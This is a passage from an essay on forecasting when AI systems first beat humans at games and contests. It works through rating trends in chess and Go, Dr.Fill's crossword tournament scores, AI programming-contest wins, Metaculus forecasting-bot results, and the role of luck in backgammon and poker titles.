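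The champion's own improvement matters less. At 2 points a year, it delays the crossing in the first calculation by about ten months. It would matter more if the program were improving only slightly faster than the champion, or if the champion learned from the machines. Kasparov predicted in 1990 that the very best players would be able to prepare for a computer's special weaknesses. In 1996 he lost the first game to Deep Blue, then changed his style and won the match.

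### Go

Go players have ranks as well as ratings. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades and then from 1 to 7 dan, while professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The weaker player can receive a handicap of about one extra stone for each amateur rank between the players.

Computers were poor at Go for decades. In the 1990s the best programs played an annual challenge against strong teenagers, roughly 6 dan, with large handicaps. The handicap they needed to win fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but progress was uneven. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not fall at all in three others. Between 2009 and 2013, a version of the leading program Zen gained close to one dan a year on an online Go server.

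Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2013 rated the best Go program at amateur 5 dan and expected it to keep gaining a rank a year. It had two amateur and nine professional ranks to climb, which would take until 2024. But professional ranks are closer together, and if three of them equal one amateur rank, a common rule of thumb, the date is 2018. The forecast therefore shifts by six years depending on a conversion that nobody had tested on programs.

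Most experts who commented on Go expected a longer wait. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more. Marsland and Schaeffer doubted in 1990 that chess search methods would work for Go. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said in 1996 that people were too far ahead for the contest to be interesting.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional Go player without a handicap when it defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

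*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates programs becoming better than any human to 2017. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which had beaten Ke. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have been able to win more than half against him. The 89–11 score corresponds to a gain of 363 Elo points, more than four years of progress at Go's average of 84 points a year, although results between two versions of one program tend to exaggerate the gain.

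Adrian (2015) posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on Metaculus on 22 December 2015, and the community forecast stood at 90% when the question closed on 1 March. This forecast is weak evidence because DeepMind had announced the result against Fan in late January, so forecasters had a month to take it into account.

The rating trend in Go was a poor guide for three reasons. First, AlphaGo used a new method, combining tree search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from self-play. Second, its developers spent far more on computing. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, and the cost of the hardware behind Go programs peaked with the match against Lee. Third, the older ratings were unreliable, because programs rarely entered human tournaments and their makers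 often used better hardware for important events. Plotting ratings against computing power instead of time would have helped less than in chess, because computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go, where programs' ratings are typically about 400 points above or below the fitted line.

### Allowing for a jump

A jump is a sudden gain worth several years of ordinary progress. Its timing is unpredictable, but a forecaster can estimate how often jumps happen and add them to the trend.

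Computer Go had one clear jump between 1970 and 2013, in 2006, when a new kind of tree search greatly improved programs. The rule of succession adds one jump and two years to that record, which gives 2 jumps in 46 years, or about 4% a year. Suppose the trend in early 2014 put the crossing ten years away, and any jump would equal ten years of progress. The chance of a crossing is then 1 − 0.96³, or 12%, within three years and 31% within nine. The trend alone would make both chances small. With jumps included, AlphaGo's win would still have been a surprise, but a much less extreme one than the trend alone implied.

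The size of the jump is harder to estimate than its frequency. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points, so a hundredfold increase adds 492, or about six years of Go's average progress. Larger jumps probably also need a new method.

Chess suggests a lower rate of large jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of progress on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from the association's switch to faster computers.

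A forecaster can raise the rate when a field has room for a sudden increase in spending. In 2013 nearly all the Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, so a large company could outspend all of them at once. Chess in 1994 was different, because IBM had been working on the problem for years and its plans were public. Coles mistakenly treated the machine IBM planned as if it already existed.

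### How long does it take to cross the human range?

When a game has no usable ratings, a forecaster can instead use other games as a reference class. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to advance from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
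| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |

The draughts figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, and the figures for StarCraft, a strategy video game, come from Korzekwa's (2020) *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*.

The spread is wide, and some of it comes from the definitions. Using the Deep Blue match as the end point would shorten the time for chess to 40 years. StarCraft's 21 years end with AlphaStar's win over a strong professional who was not the world's best player. The starting dates are even rougher. StarCraft's, for example, rests on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Programs succeeded in all four games, and leaving out games where they have not yet succeeded biases the times downwards.

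These totals help little once a program is good enough to beat professionals, because the last part of the range can take anywhere from months to years. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in November 1988, eight and a half years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In Go, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui only nineteen months before it beat Ke Jie. The public had even less warning of the match with Lee Sedol, which began six weeks after DeepMind announced the win over Fan.

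## How soon does a good placing turn into first place?

An AI that has already entered a competition has a record of placings and scores on the competition's own tasks, against its usual field. A forecaster can use that record to measure how far the AI finished behind the winner and how fast the gap has been shrinking, then estimate when it will close. This method worked fairly well for a crossword program that took nine years to reach first place, and less well for programming systems that took about two years.

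### Ranks, percentiles and score gaps

The simplest measure is the placing itself, but places are further apart in points near the top. At the 2012 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, according to the tournament's *Standings* (2012), the solver in 139th place scored 10,075 points, 50th place scored 11,215, 17th scored 11,715 and fourth scored 12,215. Gaining a place took an average of about 13 points between 139th and 50th, and about 38 between 17th and fourth.

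A percentile, here the share of the human field that the AI beat, at least allows for the number of entrants:

**share beaten = (number of people − people ahead of the AI) / number of people**

A percentile understates the gaps near the top. An AI that has beaten 98% of 700 people still has to pass the fourteen who are hardest to beat. Percentiles from different competitions are also not comparable. An AI that finishes behind only one of twelve elite finalists has beaten 92% of them, which may be a far better performance than beating 98% of several hundred students.

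The score gap (the winner's score minus the AI's) is usually the best measure because scores decide the title. The forecaster calculates the gap for each edition, fits a straight line by least squares and extends it to zero, as with ratings. The forecaster then uses the scatter of the results around the line to estimate the chance of first place at each future edition. If the maximum score changes a lot between editions, expressing the gap as a percentage of the winner's score works better.

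### Dr.Fill's nine tournaments

Matthew Ginsberg, a programmer who also writes crosswords, first brought his program Dr.Fill to the tournament in 2012. It solved the same seven puzzles as the human contestants but was never an official entrant. *Automated Crossword Solving* (Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the scoring rules: 10 points for each correct word, 150 for a perfect puzzle, and 25 for each full minute left, minus 25 for each wrong letter.

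The table combines their list of Dr.Fill's results with the numbers of contestants in the tournament's *Capsule History of the Tournament*. The last column compares every result with 12,300 points, because Now I Know's *The Race to Letter the Boxes* (2019) reports that Dan Feyer led in 2019 with 12,305. Scores near the top were similar in other years when people met in person. A total of 12,215 earned fourth place in 2012 and, according to the tournament's *Standings* for 2022, second place that year.

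| Year | Placing | People | Share beaten | Score | Compared with 12,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 141st | 592 | 76% | 10,060 | −2,240 |
| 2013 | 92nd | 572 | 84% | 10,550 | −1,750 |
| 2014 | 67th | 580 | 89% | 10,790 | −1,510 |
| 2015 | 55th | 567 | 90% | 10,920 | −1,380 |
| 2016 | 41st | 575 | 93% | 11,205 | −1,095 |
| 2017 | 11th | 619 | 98% | 11,795 | −505 |
| 2018 | 78th | 674 | 89% | 10,740 | −1,560 |
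| 2019 | 14th | 741 | 98% | 11,795 | −505 |
| 2021 | 1st | 1,033 | 100% | 12,825 | +525 |

The organisers cancelled the 2020 edition because of the pandemic. Their history lists 104th place for 2013 instead of 92nd, which would lower the share of entrants beaten to 82%.

A straight line through the first six placings improves by 23 places a year and predicts a rank of minus 14 for 2018. The scores give more sensible answers:

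| | Results up to 2017 | Results up to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | 308 points | 195 points |
| Typical distance of a result from the line | 138 points | 389 points |
| Line reaches 12,300 | Just after the 2019 edition | Just after the 2022 edition |
| Edges of the 95% prediction band pass 12,300 by | 2018 and 2022 | 2020 and 2046 |
| Score predicted for 2021 | 12,887 | 12,055 |

In 2017 the line implied a 45% chance that Dr.Fill would reach 12,300 in 2019, and an 85% chance in 2020. The program fell to 78th in 2018, scoring about 700 points below the 95% band, and in 2019 it only got back to its 2017 score. Those two results cut the estimated yearly gain by more than a third, almost tripled the scatter, and widened the interval for first place from four years to 26.

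In 2021 Dr.Fill scored 12,825, and the best human scored 12,810. The line from 2017 was within 62 points of the program's score, while the line from 2019 was 770 too low. Luck played a part, since nobody in 2017 could have known that the 2021 tournament would be online or that Dr.Fill would have a new component by then. But in a least-squares fit, one terrible year can also pull the whole line down. A forecaster can reduce this effect by taking the median of the slopes between all pairs of years. With the results up to 2019, that method gives a gain of 219 points a year and reaches 12,300 just after the 2021 edition.

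A much older result would have helped too. Wallace and colleagues list a score of 6,215 for Proverb, a crossword program from 1998 that would have come 213th out of 252. A straight line from that score to Dr.Fill's in 2012 rises by 275 points a year and predicts a first win in 2020. Two scores from different programs, one of which never competed, are weak evidence of a trend, but the forecast would have been only a year off, nine years ahead.

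In 2020 Dr.Fill took part unofficially in another crossword contest, Boswords, and scored 11,218, ahead of the next-best score of 10,994. Based on the line from 2019, it had about a one in three chance of reaching 12,300 in 2021, and the Boswords result gave a forecaster good reason to raise that estimate.

### What the gap consisted of

*Dr. Fill in the blanks* (Debray, 2022) explains that Dr.Fill was much faster than the best human solvers from the start but made too many mistakes. Every square belongs to two words, so one wrong letter in an otherwise perfect puzzle loses the solver 195 points: 20 for the two words, 25 from the time bonus, and the 150 for a perfect puzzle. In 2019 Dr.Fill finished 510 points behind Feyer, the equivalent of two or three puzzles with one wrong letter each.

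By the same arithmetic, Dr.Fill's 2021 win was narrow. It solved five puzzles perfectly and lost 435 points to three errors in the other two. Without them it would have scored 13,260. It still finished ahead of the best human, but one more wrong letter, in one of the five perfect puzzles, would have left it on 12,630, behind at least seven people in the tournament's *2021 final rankings* (2021). According to the tournament's *43rd ACPT* (2021), 119 people solved all seven puzzles without a mistake, so Dr.Fill won on speed.

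With only seven puzzles, the score would vary even if the program never changed. Wallace and colleagues found that Dr.Fill, without the new component, solved 70.5% of the 2021 New York Times puzzles perfectly. At that rate, the number of perfect puzzles in a set of seven has a standard deviation of 1.2, worth at least 235 points. Results up to 2017 typically strayed from the line by only 138 points. Unless tournament puzzles are much more uniform than newspaper ones, those six results were unusually close to the line, and a forecaster relying on them in 2017 would have drawn too narrow a band.

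Tests on old puzzles were even less reliable. Ginsberg's own paper, *Dr.Fill* (2014), reports that one version of the program would have come 89th in the 2010 tournament. By March 2012 a later version had come first in three of fifteen simulated tournaments, and Ginsberg guessed that it would finish in the top 30 or so at the live event (Zimmer, 2012, *Rise of the crossword robots*). It came 141st, after doing badly on two of the puzzles. Ginsberg had been using old puzzles to find and correct the program's weaknesses, which made it look stronger on them than on new ones, so one live result is better evidence than several simulated ones.

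### Programming contests

The programming record is shorter and covers several competitions. The International Olympiad in Informatics is for school students, and the ICPC is for university teams. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to its yearly World Tour Finals. The algorithm division requires exact solutions to mathematical problems, and the heuristic division ranks contestants by their score on an open-ended task.

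Most of the results below are in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

| Date | Contest | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Informatics olympiad | OpenAI | 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal |
| July 2025 | World Tour Finals, heuristic | OpenAI | Second; the winner scored about 9.5% more |
| August 2025 | Informatics olympiad | OpenAI | 98th percentile, behind five of 330 people |
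| September 2025 | ICPC finals | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems; the best human team solved 11 |
| December 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | First of 804 |
| July 2026 | World Tour Finals, heuristic | OpenAI | First |
| July 2026 | World Tour Finals, algorithm | OpenAI | First, by 8,300 points to 4,300 |

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) describes the AI's part in the event as an exhibition match, which can make the record of placings confusing. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), one human finalist lists himself as the 2025 runner-up, although OpenAI's system came second in that year's combined ranking. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a published placing counts the AI.

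### August 2025: what could a forecaster have said?

At the end of August 2025, a forecaster had two olympiad results and one second place. The olympiad results are percentiles, which compress differences in ability near the top, so it helps to convert them to standard deviations first. If contestants' ability roughly follows a bell curve, the 49th percentile is about average and the 98th is 2.1 standard deviations above it. Coming first among 330 people typically takes about 2.9. OpenAI's system had gained 2.1 standard deviations in a year, and at that pace it would gain the remaining 0.8 in about five months. First place at the next olympiad therefore looked likely, although nobody could tell from two results whether the pace was steady.

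For the heuristic division, there was one placing and so no trend. The forecaster could still ask how much the system had to gain on the best human. Each final has only one task, and some tasks suit an AI much better than others, so the result could easily swing by 10% either way. With that as the standard deviation, which is a guess, the chances are:

| AI's gain on the best human by July 2026 | Chance of finishing first |
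|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 85% |

Weighting the four rows equally gives a 47% chance of winning. Multiplying that by a 90% chance that OpenAI would enter again gives a forecast of 42%. Computer chess suggests a lower chance, since the previous runner-up won the engine championship in only 7 of 27 seasons, but chess engines were not improving as fast as OpenAI's programming systems.

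No AI had placed in the algorithm division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in it in 2025. A forecaster might have put the chance of entry in 2026 at 60% and the chance of winning, given entry, at 40%, which gives a 24% chance of a win that year. These are also guesses, supported only by the rapid rise at the olympiad.

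The chance of winning both divisions was harder to estimate, because the same improvement in the underlying model would help in both. Multiplying 42% by 24% gives 10%, but that treats the two wins as independent, so the right figure lay between 10% and 24%.

OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic task meant to favour humans, yet the previous year's winner, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that no human solved. The margins suggest that the forecasts of 42% and 24% assumed too little progress, although two wins at those odds do not prove them wrong. A forecaster who assumed a 20% gain in the heuristic division would have been closer.

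### What happened in between

The forecast should have risen during the year. At the ICPC finals in September, OpenAI's general model GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems, as many as the best human team. An experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. This perfect score doesn't measure how much stronger the system was than the best team, because there were no more problems to solve. In December, ALE-Agent came first in a large heuristic contest, although against a different field from the final.

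Even so, AI systems may have become able to win the algorithm division only in the months before the final. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the final's livestream that his team's systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. He made the remark in passing and gave no scores to support it, but it is consistent with OpenAI's absence from the division in 2025. Those earlier systems might still have won, since the problems were exceptionally hard and even the best humans were struggling. Minaiev said that two of the problems were well beyond any AtCoder problem the team had seen.

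If the remark is roughly right, OpenAI's systems made much of the progress they needed in the second half of the period between two yearly finals. One placing a year is too infrequent to track progress that fast, so a forecaster needs results from more frequent contests or from tests of current models on past finals' problems. OpenAI's team ran such tests and found that its system usually solved all the problems in under an hour. In the actual final, one problem took about three hours and another took even longer. As with Dr.Fill, the tests on old problems overestimated the system's speed, but this time its margin was large enough to make up for the difference.

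### Missing results

Developers prefer contests in which they expect to do well, so their recorded placings are better than they would be if they entered every contest. This selection bias has little effect on Dr.Fill's record because Ginsberg brought the program back every year, including the year after it fell to 78th. OpenAI's record at the World Tour Finals consists of only a second place and two firsts because OpenAI did not enter the 2025 algorithm division. A forecaster should record that contest as "not good enough to enter" instead of leaving it blank.

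Selective publicity adds another bias. Suppose a developer enters ten contests, with a 10% chance of winning each, and announces only its victories. It has a 65% chance of winning at least one. Before treating ALE-Agent's first place among 804 as typical, a forecaster should find out how many other contests it entered and where it finished in them.

### When the system changes

A trend line through yearly placings often connects results from different systems. Caulfield, in *Putting in a Good Word*, reports that a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, contacted Ginsberg a month before the 2021 tournament. The group's neural network, trained on more than six million crossword clues and answers, took over proposing answers, while Ginsberg's software still fitted them into the grid. The network could match clues by meaning, whereas the old program had struggled with clues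 that shared no words with those in its database.

It is hard to say how much of the win came from this change. On the New York Times puzzles, the new component raised the share of perfect solutions only from 70.5% to 73.7%. Dr.Fill's tournament score rose by 1,030 points between 2019 and 2021, but the best human score also rose, by 505, so the puzzles or the online format probably made high scores easier. The network may have helped more with tournament puzzles than with newspaper ones, and the rest of the gain could be luck. After the tournament, the Berkeley group replaced Ginsberg's grid software too. The finished system solved 81.7% of the newspaper puzzles perfectly and would have scored 13,065 in the tournament, 255 more than the best human.

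A trend can be useful even when the entrant changes systems. OpenAI entered newer models each year, so its trend describes the best system the company had at the time. A forecaster can extend that trend as long as future changes are about as large as past ones. The trend becomes unreliable when the people or funding behind the entrant change. Dr.Fill's scores up to 2019 measured how fast one programmer could improve one program, so they could not be used to predict what a university research group might add. A forecaster can allow for such a change by adding a yearly chance of a jump, as with Go.

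Someone also has to keep entering the system. A month after the 2021 tournament, Caulfield reported that Ginsberg was already working on improvements to Dr.Fill for the next one, but Ginsberg retired it from competition that August. A straight line through all nine of its scores gives about 12,660 for 2022, well above 12,300, but by then there was almost no chance that it would enter.

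## Why can an AI win a title before it is the best competitor?

Ratings and score gaps measure how good an AI is, but a title goes to whoever does best in one edition of the contest. When an edition has only a few games or a few dozen questions, the best entrant often loses. This luck can bring an AI's first win forward or delay it, depending on how long the contest is, how many entrants it has and how often it takes place.

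### Short and long matches

Suppose an AI wins each game against the champion with probability p, draws are impossible, and the games are independent. In a best-of-n match, with n odd, the AI needs k = (n + 1)/2 wins. It has to win the last game it plays, and before that it can afford up to k − 1 losses. Adding up the possibilities gives:

**chance of winning the match = p^k × [1 + C(k, 1)(1 − p) + C(k + 1, 2)(1 − p)² + … + C(2k − 2, k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 1)]**

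C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which here counts the orders in which the losses can come. In a best-of-three match k is 2, so the formula shortens to p² × [1 + 2(1 − p)]. An AI that wins 45% of games therefore has a 0.2025 × 2.1, or 43%, chance of winning the match.

| Chance of winning a game | Best of 3 | Best of 7 | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 32% |
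| 40% | 35% | 29% | 17% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 3% |

An AI that wins 45% of its games against the champion is about 35 Elo points behind, or roughly a year of average progress for chess programs. It would still win about two in five best-of-seven matches. Over 21 games, its chance falls to one in three, because luck matters less in a longer match.

### Several AIs in one field

In a tournament with N equally good contestants, each wins with chance 1/N. If m of them are AIs, the formula is:

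**chance that an AI wins = m / N**

If fifty competitors are equally good, a single AI among them has a 2% chance of winning the title, and five AIs have a 10% chance between them. The first win can therefore come sooner if more developers enter AIs, even if no AI improves.

N, the number of contestants, should include only those with a real chance of winning. About 1,130 people entered the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions. If five AIs as good as those 54 had entered, the chance that one of them won would have been 5/59, or 8%. Counting all the entrants would give 0.4%.

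The AIs also have to make different forecasts from one another, because five bots that always make the same forecasts have no better chance of winning than one. Many forecasting bots use the same underlying models, so their mistakes probably overlap. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 bot tournament, and the ten highest-placed respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

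When one contestant is better than the others, its chance of winning depends on how large its advantage is compared with the luck in a single edition. In the next table, all the rivals are equally good, luck adds a random amount from a bell curve to every score, and the advantage is measured in standard deviations of that luck.

| The AI's advantage | 10 entrants | 100 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
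|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 34% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 67% | 32% | 12% |

An AI with an advantage of one standard deviation would outscore any particular rival 76% of the time. It would still lose eleven out of twelve tournaments with 100 entrants, because at least one of the other 99 is usually very lucky. If ten such AIs entered against 90 people, one of the ten would win 53% of the time, although each would have only about a 5% chance.

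### Frequent editions

If the hazard h is the same in every edition, the chance of a first win within k editions is 1 − (1 − h)^k. With a 15% hazard and three editions a year, the chance of a first win within a year is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. The chance passes one half at the fifth edition. Five editions take less than two years when there are three a year, but a competition held every four years takes sixteen years to go from its first edition to its fifth.

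The total probability is lower if the 15% mainly reflects doubt about how good the AI is, because each edition without a win then makes a win in the next one less likely.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup meets all these conditions. It takes place three times a year, several developers enter bots, and each edition has only about fifty or sixty questions. Participants give probabilities for events in the following months, such as election results or the oil price, and can change them until a question closes. According to the Hindustan Times, the most points go to those who are closest to the truth for longest.

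| Edition | Best AI | Placing | Forecast made at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | Best bot would score 57% as much as the top five; it scored over 80% |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th | Mantic would come 11th |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | |
| Summer 2026 | laertes | 1st | 15% chance that a bot would win |

Mantic, like Preseen, is a start-up that builds forecasting systems. When the summer 2025 cup opened, participants expected the best bot to score 40% of the average of the top human performers. By late August the median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) was 56.9%, with the middle half of the probability between 43.7% and 67.4%. The actual figure was over 80%, well above that range. For the fall edition, 46 Metaculus forecasters gave Mantic a median placing of 11th and a range from 6th to 27th, and Mantic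 again did better than the range, placing above 6th.

Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built laertes, the bot that won in summer 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Inc. Russia reports that Mantic came second, ahead of every human. Two people came third and fourth, and another AI came fifth.

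### How much of the result was luck?

The standings changed a lot. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Preseen's bot, third in the spring, was 40th in the summer cup. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, Telling the Future showed laertes leading with 661 points, the human forecaster benshindel second with 621, and Mantic fifth with 533. Mantic then rose three places to second.

One question can change the gap between two forecasters by more than the 40 points that separated first and second. Early in the summer, Mantic gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average participant gave him about 30%. He won. The cup's scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual result, so a forecaster who stayed at 40% throughout would have scored 100 × ln(0.40/0.30), or 29 points, more than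 one who stayed at 30%. If de la Espriella had lost, the first forecaster would have scored 15 points less than the second. The result therefore changed the gap between them by 44 points, though their forecasts differed by only ten percentage points.

The bots' own tournament gives a rough measure of how much luck affects a whole edition. In spring 2026 it had 297 questions, and the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9. Metaculus's 95% confidence intervals for these averages were about 8.5 points wide, too wide to establish that any of the ten was better than the others. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide, or 21 points, more than three times the gap between first and tenth. The two events score forecasts slightly differently, but fifty questions are clearly too few to identify the best forecaster.

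Luck aside, the format also helps bots because the cup rewards forecasts for as long as a question stays open. Participants therefore gain by answering early, answering every question and updating often. A bot can check the news on every question many times a day, so it can finish ahead of people who would forecast better if everyone answered once, at the same time.

### Was 15% a bad forecast?

Astral Codex Ten reported the 15% estimate in July, when at least two AIs were in the provisional top ten. If all ten had been equally likely to win, and nobody else could, two AIs would have had a combined 20% chance. People outside the top ten could also win, so 15% was a reasonable estimate on the standings alone. By 20 August, AIs held five of the top ten places, including first, and the same method would have given at least 50%.

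The win is weak evidence against the 15% forecast. Suppose a rival forecaster had said 40%, which would make the win 2.7 times as likely (0.40/0.15). Someone who had considered the two forecasters equally credible should now think there is a 73% chance that the rival's estimate was better. If no AI had won, they should have put 59% on the forecaster who said 15%. The forecast of 95% for a win before 2030 also came true, but a forecaster who had said 80% would look almost as good.

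The three cup forecasts together are stronger evidence of a consistent error than the single forecast of 15%, because all three were too low. Forecasters gave at most a 25% chance to AI results as good as the summer 2025 score, and the same was true of the fall 2025 placing. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, meaning that events with a stated chance of 25% happen a quarter of the time, the chance of three results at least this good for the AIs would have been at most 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.15, or about 1%. The three figures can be multiplied because each group of forecasters could already see the earlier results. Three forecasts is a small sample, and people looking back are more likely to pick out forecasts that missed. Still, the pattern suggests that Metaculus forecasters underestimated how fast the bots were improving.

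### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also runs a separate comparison that leaves less to luck and removes the advantage of constant updating. A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answers about a hundred of the questions in the bot tournament. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the professionals. Bots cannot see the professionals' answers, and only the forecasts in place when a question closes count. For a question that turns out "yes", the score is:

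**head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)**

If the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% probability and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Converting the average score back into a ratio gives the typical probability the bots put on the actual outcome as a share of the professionals' probability.

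| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.89 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.91 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.84 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 | 1.00 |

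The professionals have won all six rounds, though three of those wins, including the last two, were not statistically significant. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest round, from which the interval in the last row is derived. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed −0.26, in either direction, would occur about 94% of the time. The result therefore gives no sign of which team is better, and the interval is wide enough that either could have a real advantage of several points.

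In the professional series, the bots' scores got worse over the first four rounds, so a straight line through them would have been a very poor guide to what followed. Metaculus notes that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout those rounds. They then closed almost the whole gap with the professionals within a year. In the cup, AIs' placings improved in every edition from summer 2025 onwards, so anyone forecasting the cup from the professional series alone would have expected a much longer wait for an AI to win.

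Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer when a bot won the cup. Nine had done so in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so the typical bot was still far behind. An AI win required only one bot to finish first, and the cup's human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

Projections of ability pointed to a later date than the September cup win. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the professionals by mid-2027, but that was for standard models with a simple prompt, and specialised bots do better. Astral Codex Ten allowed nine months of extra progress for the specialised software, which left the best AIs about 5 points behind the professionals in July 2026. At the models' usual gain of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up around the end of the year,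 a few months after the cup win.

There is also evidence that AIs had already caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached that conclusion in July for the institute's own set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. An AI therefore won the cup while the best humans were level with the best AIs, or slightly ahead.

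A bot team's first win over the professionals could also come from luck. If the two teams stay equally good, the bots have a 50% chance of outscoring the professionals in each round and a 98% chance of doing so at least once in six rounds. The community forecast in Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* is also 98% for a win before 2030, up from 91% in an earlier forecast. The reasons listed there include the growing number of tournaments and the need for only one victory.

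### Backgammon in 1979

In backgammon, the gap between a first win and real superiority was much longer. In July 1979 the program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa of Italy, who had just become world champion, 7–1 in a match to seven points in Monte Carlo for a $5,000 prize. It was an exhibition, so the title was not at stake, but no program had beaten a reigning world champion at a board game before.

BKG 9.8 won because it had better dice. Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, analysed the match and concluded that Villa had played better. The program had missed the best move in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, while Villa made hardly any technical errors.

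The rating formula of the First Internet Backgammon Server, an online club, gives an idea of how often this should happen. For a match to n points against an opponent rated D points higher, it is:

**chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(D × √n / 2000))**

Nobody has a reliable rating for BKG 9.8 on that scale. If it was 200 points weaker than Villa, it had a 35% chance of winning a seven-point match, and if it was 300 points weaker, 29%. In a 25-point match, a 200-point deficit would have cut its chance to 24%. Its win was lucky but not extraordinary. The 7–1 score makes the win look more decisive than it was, because players can double the stakes during a game, so two or three games may decide a short match.

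No program played the best humans on nearly equal terms until the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon, written by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over forty games. A forecaster who took the 1979 match as the date programs reached that level would have been more than a decade too early.

### A poker title

An AI can also be the best competitor and still be unlikely to win a title, as poker shows. Programs have been better than top professionals at some forms of the game for years. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite players at six-player no-limit hold'em. Its developers needed 10,000 hands and a statistical method for reducing the effect of luck to show that it was better. A player in the main event of the World Series of Poker gets far fewer hands and has to outlast a field that has recently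 numbered around 10,000.

Everyone starts with the same number of chips, and the winner ends up with all of them. In a field of 10,000, the winner's stack has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13.3 doublings. If a player's chance of doubling their stack before going broke is always q, their chance of winning the title is q^13.3. Real tournaments are less regular, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude.

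| Chance of each doubling | Chance of winning the event | Yearly entries for an even chance of one title |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (average player) | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 55% | 1 in 2,800 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 890 | 600 |
| 70% | 1 in 110 | 80 |

Nobody has measured q for a superhuman program. Even a q of 60% would make a program eleven times as likely to win as an average entrant, and 70% is probably too generous, because many of the largest pots depend on cards that neither player can influence. A program would need to succeed in 95% of its doublings to have an even chance of winning in a given year. So even if the rules let it enter, an AI could be the best player in the world and not win this title for centuries.

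Entering many copies of a program would raise the chance of a title more than any plausible improvement in its play. A hundred copies, each with a 60% chance per doubling, would together have about an 11% chance of winning, or slightly less because they would sometimes knock each other out.

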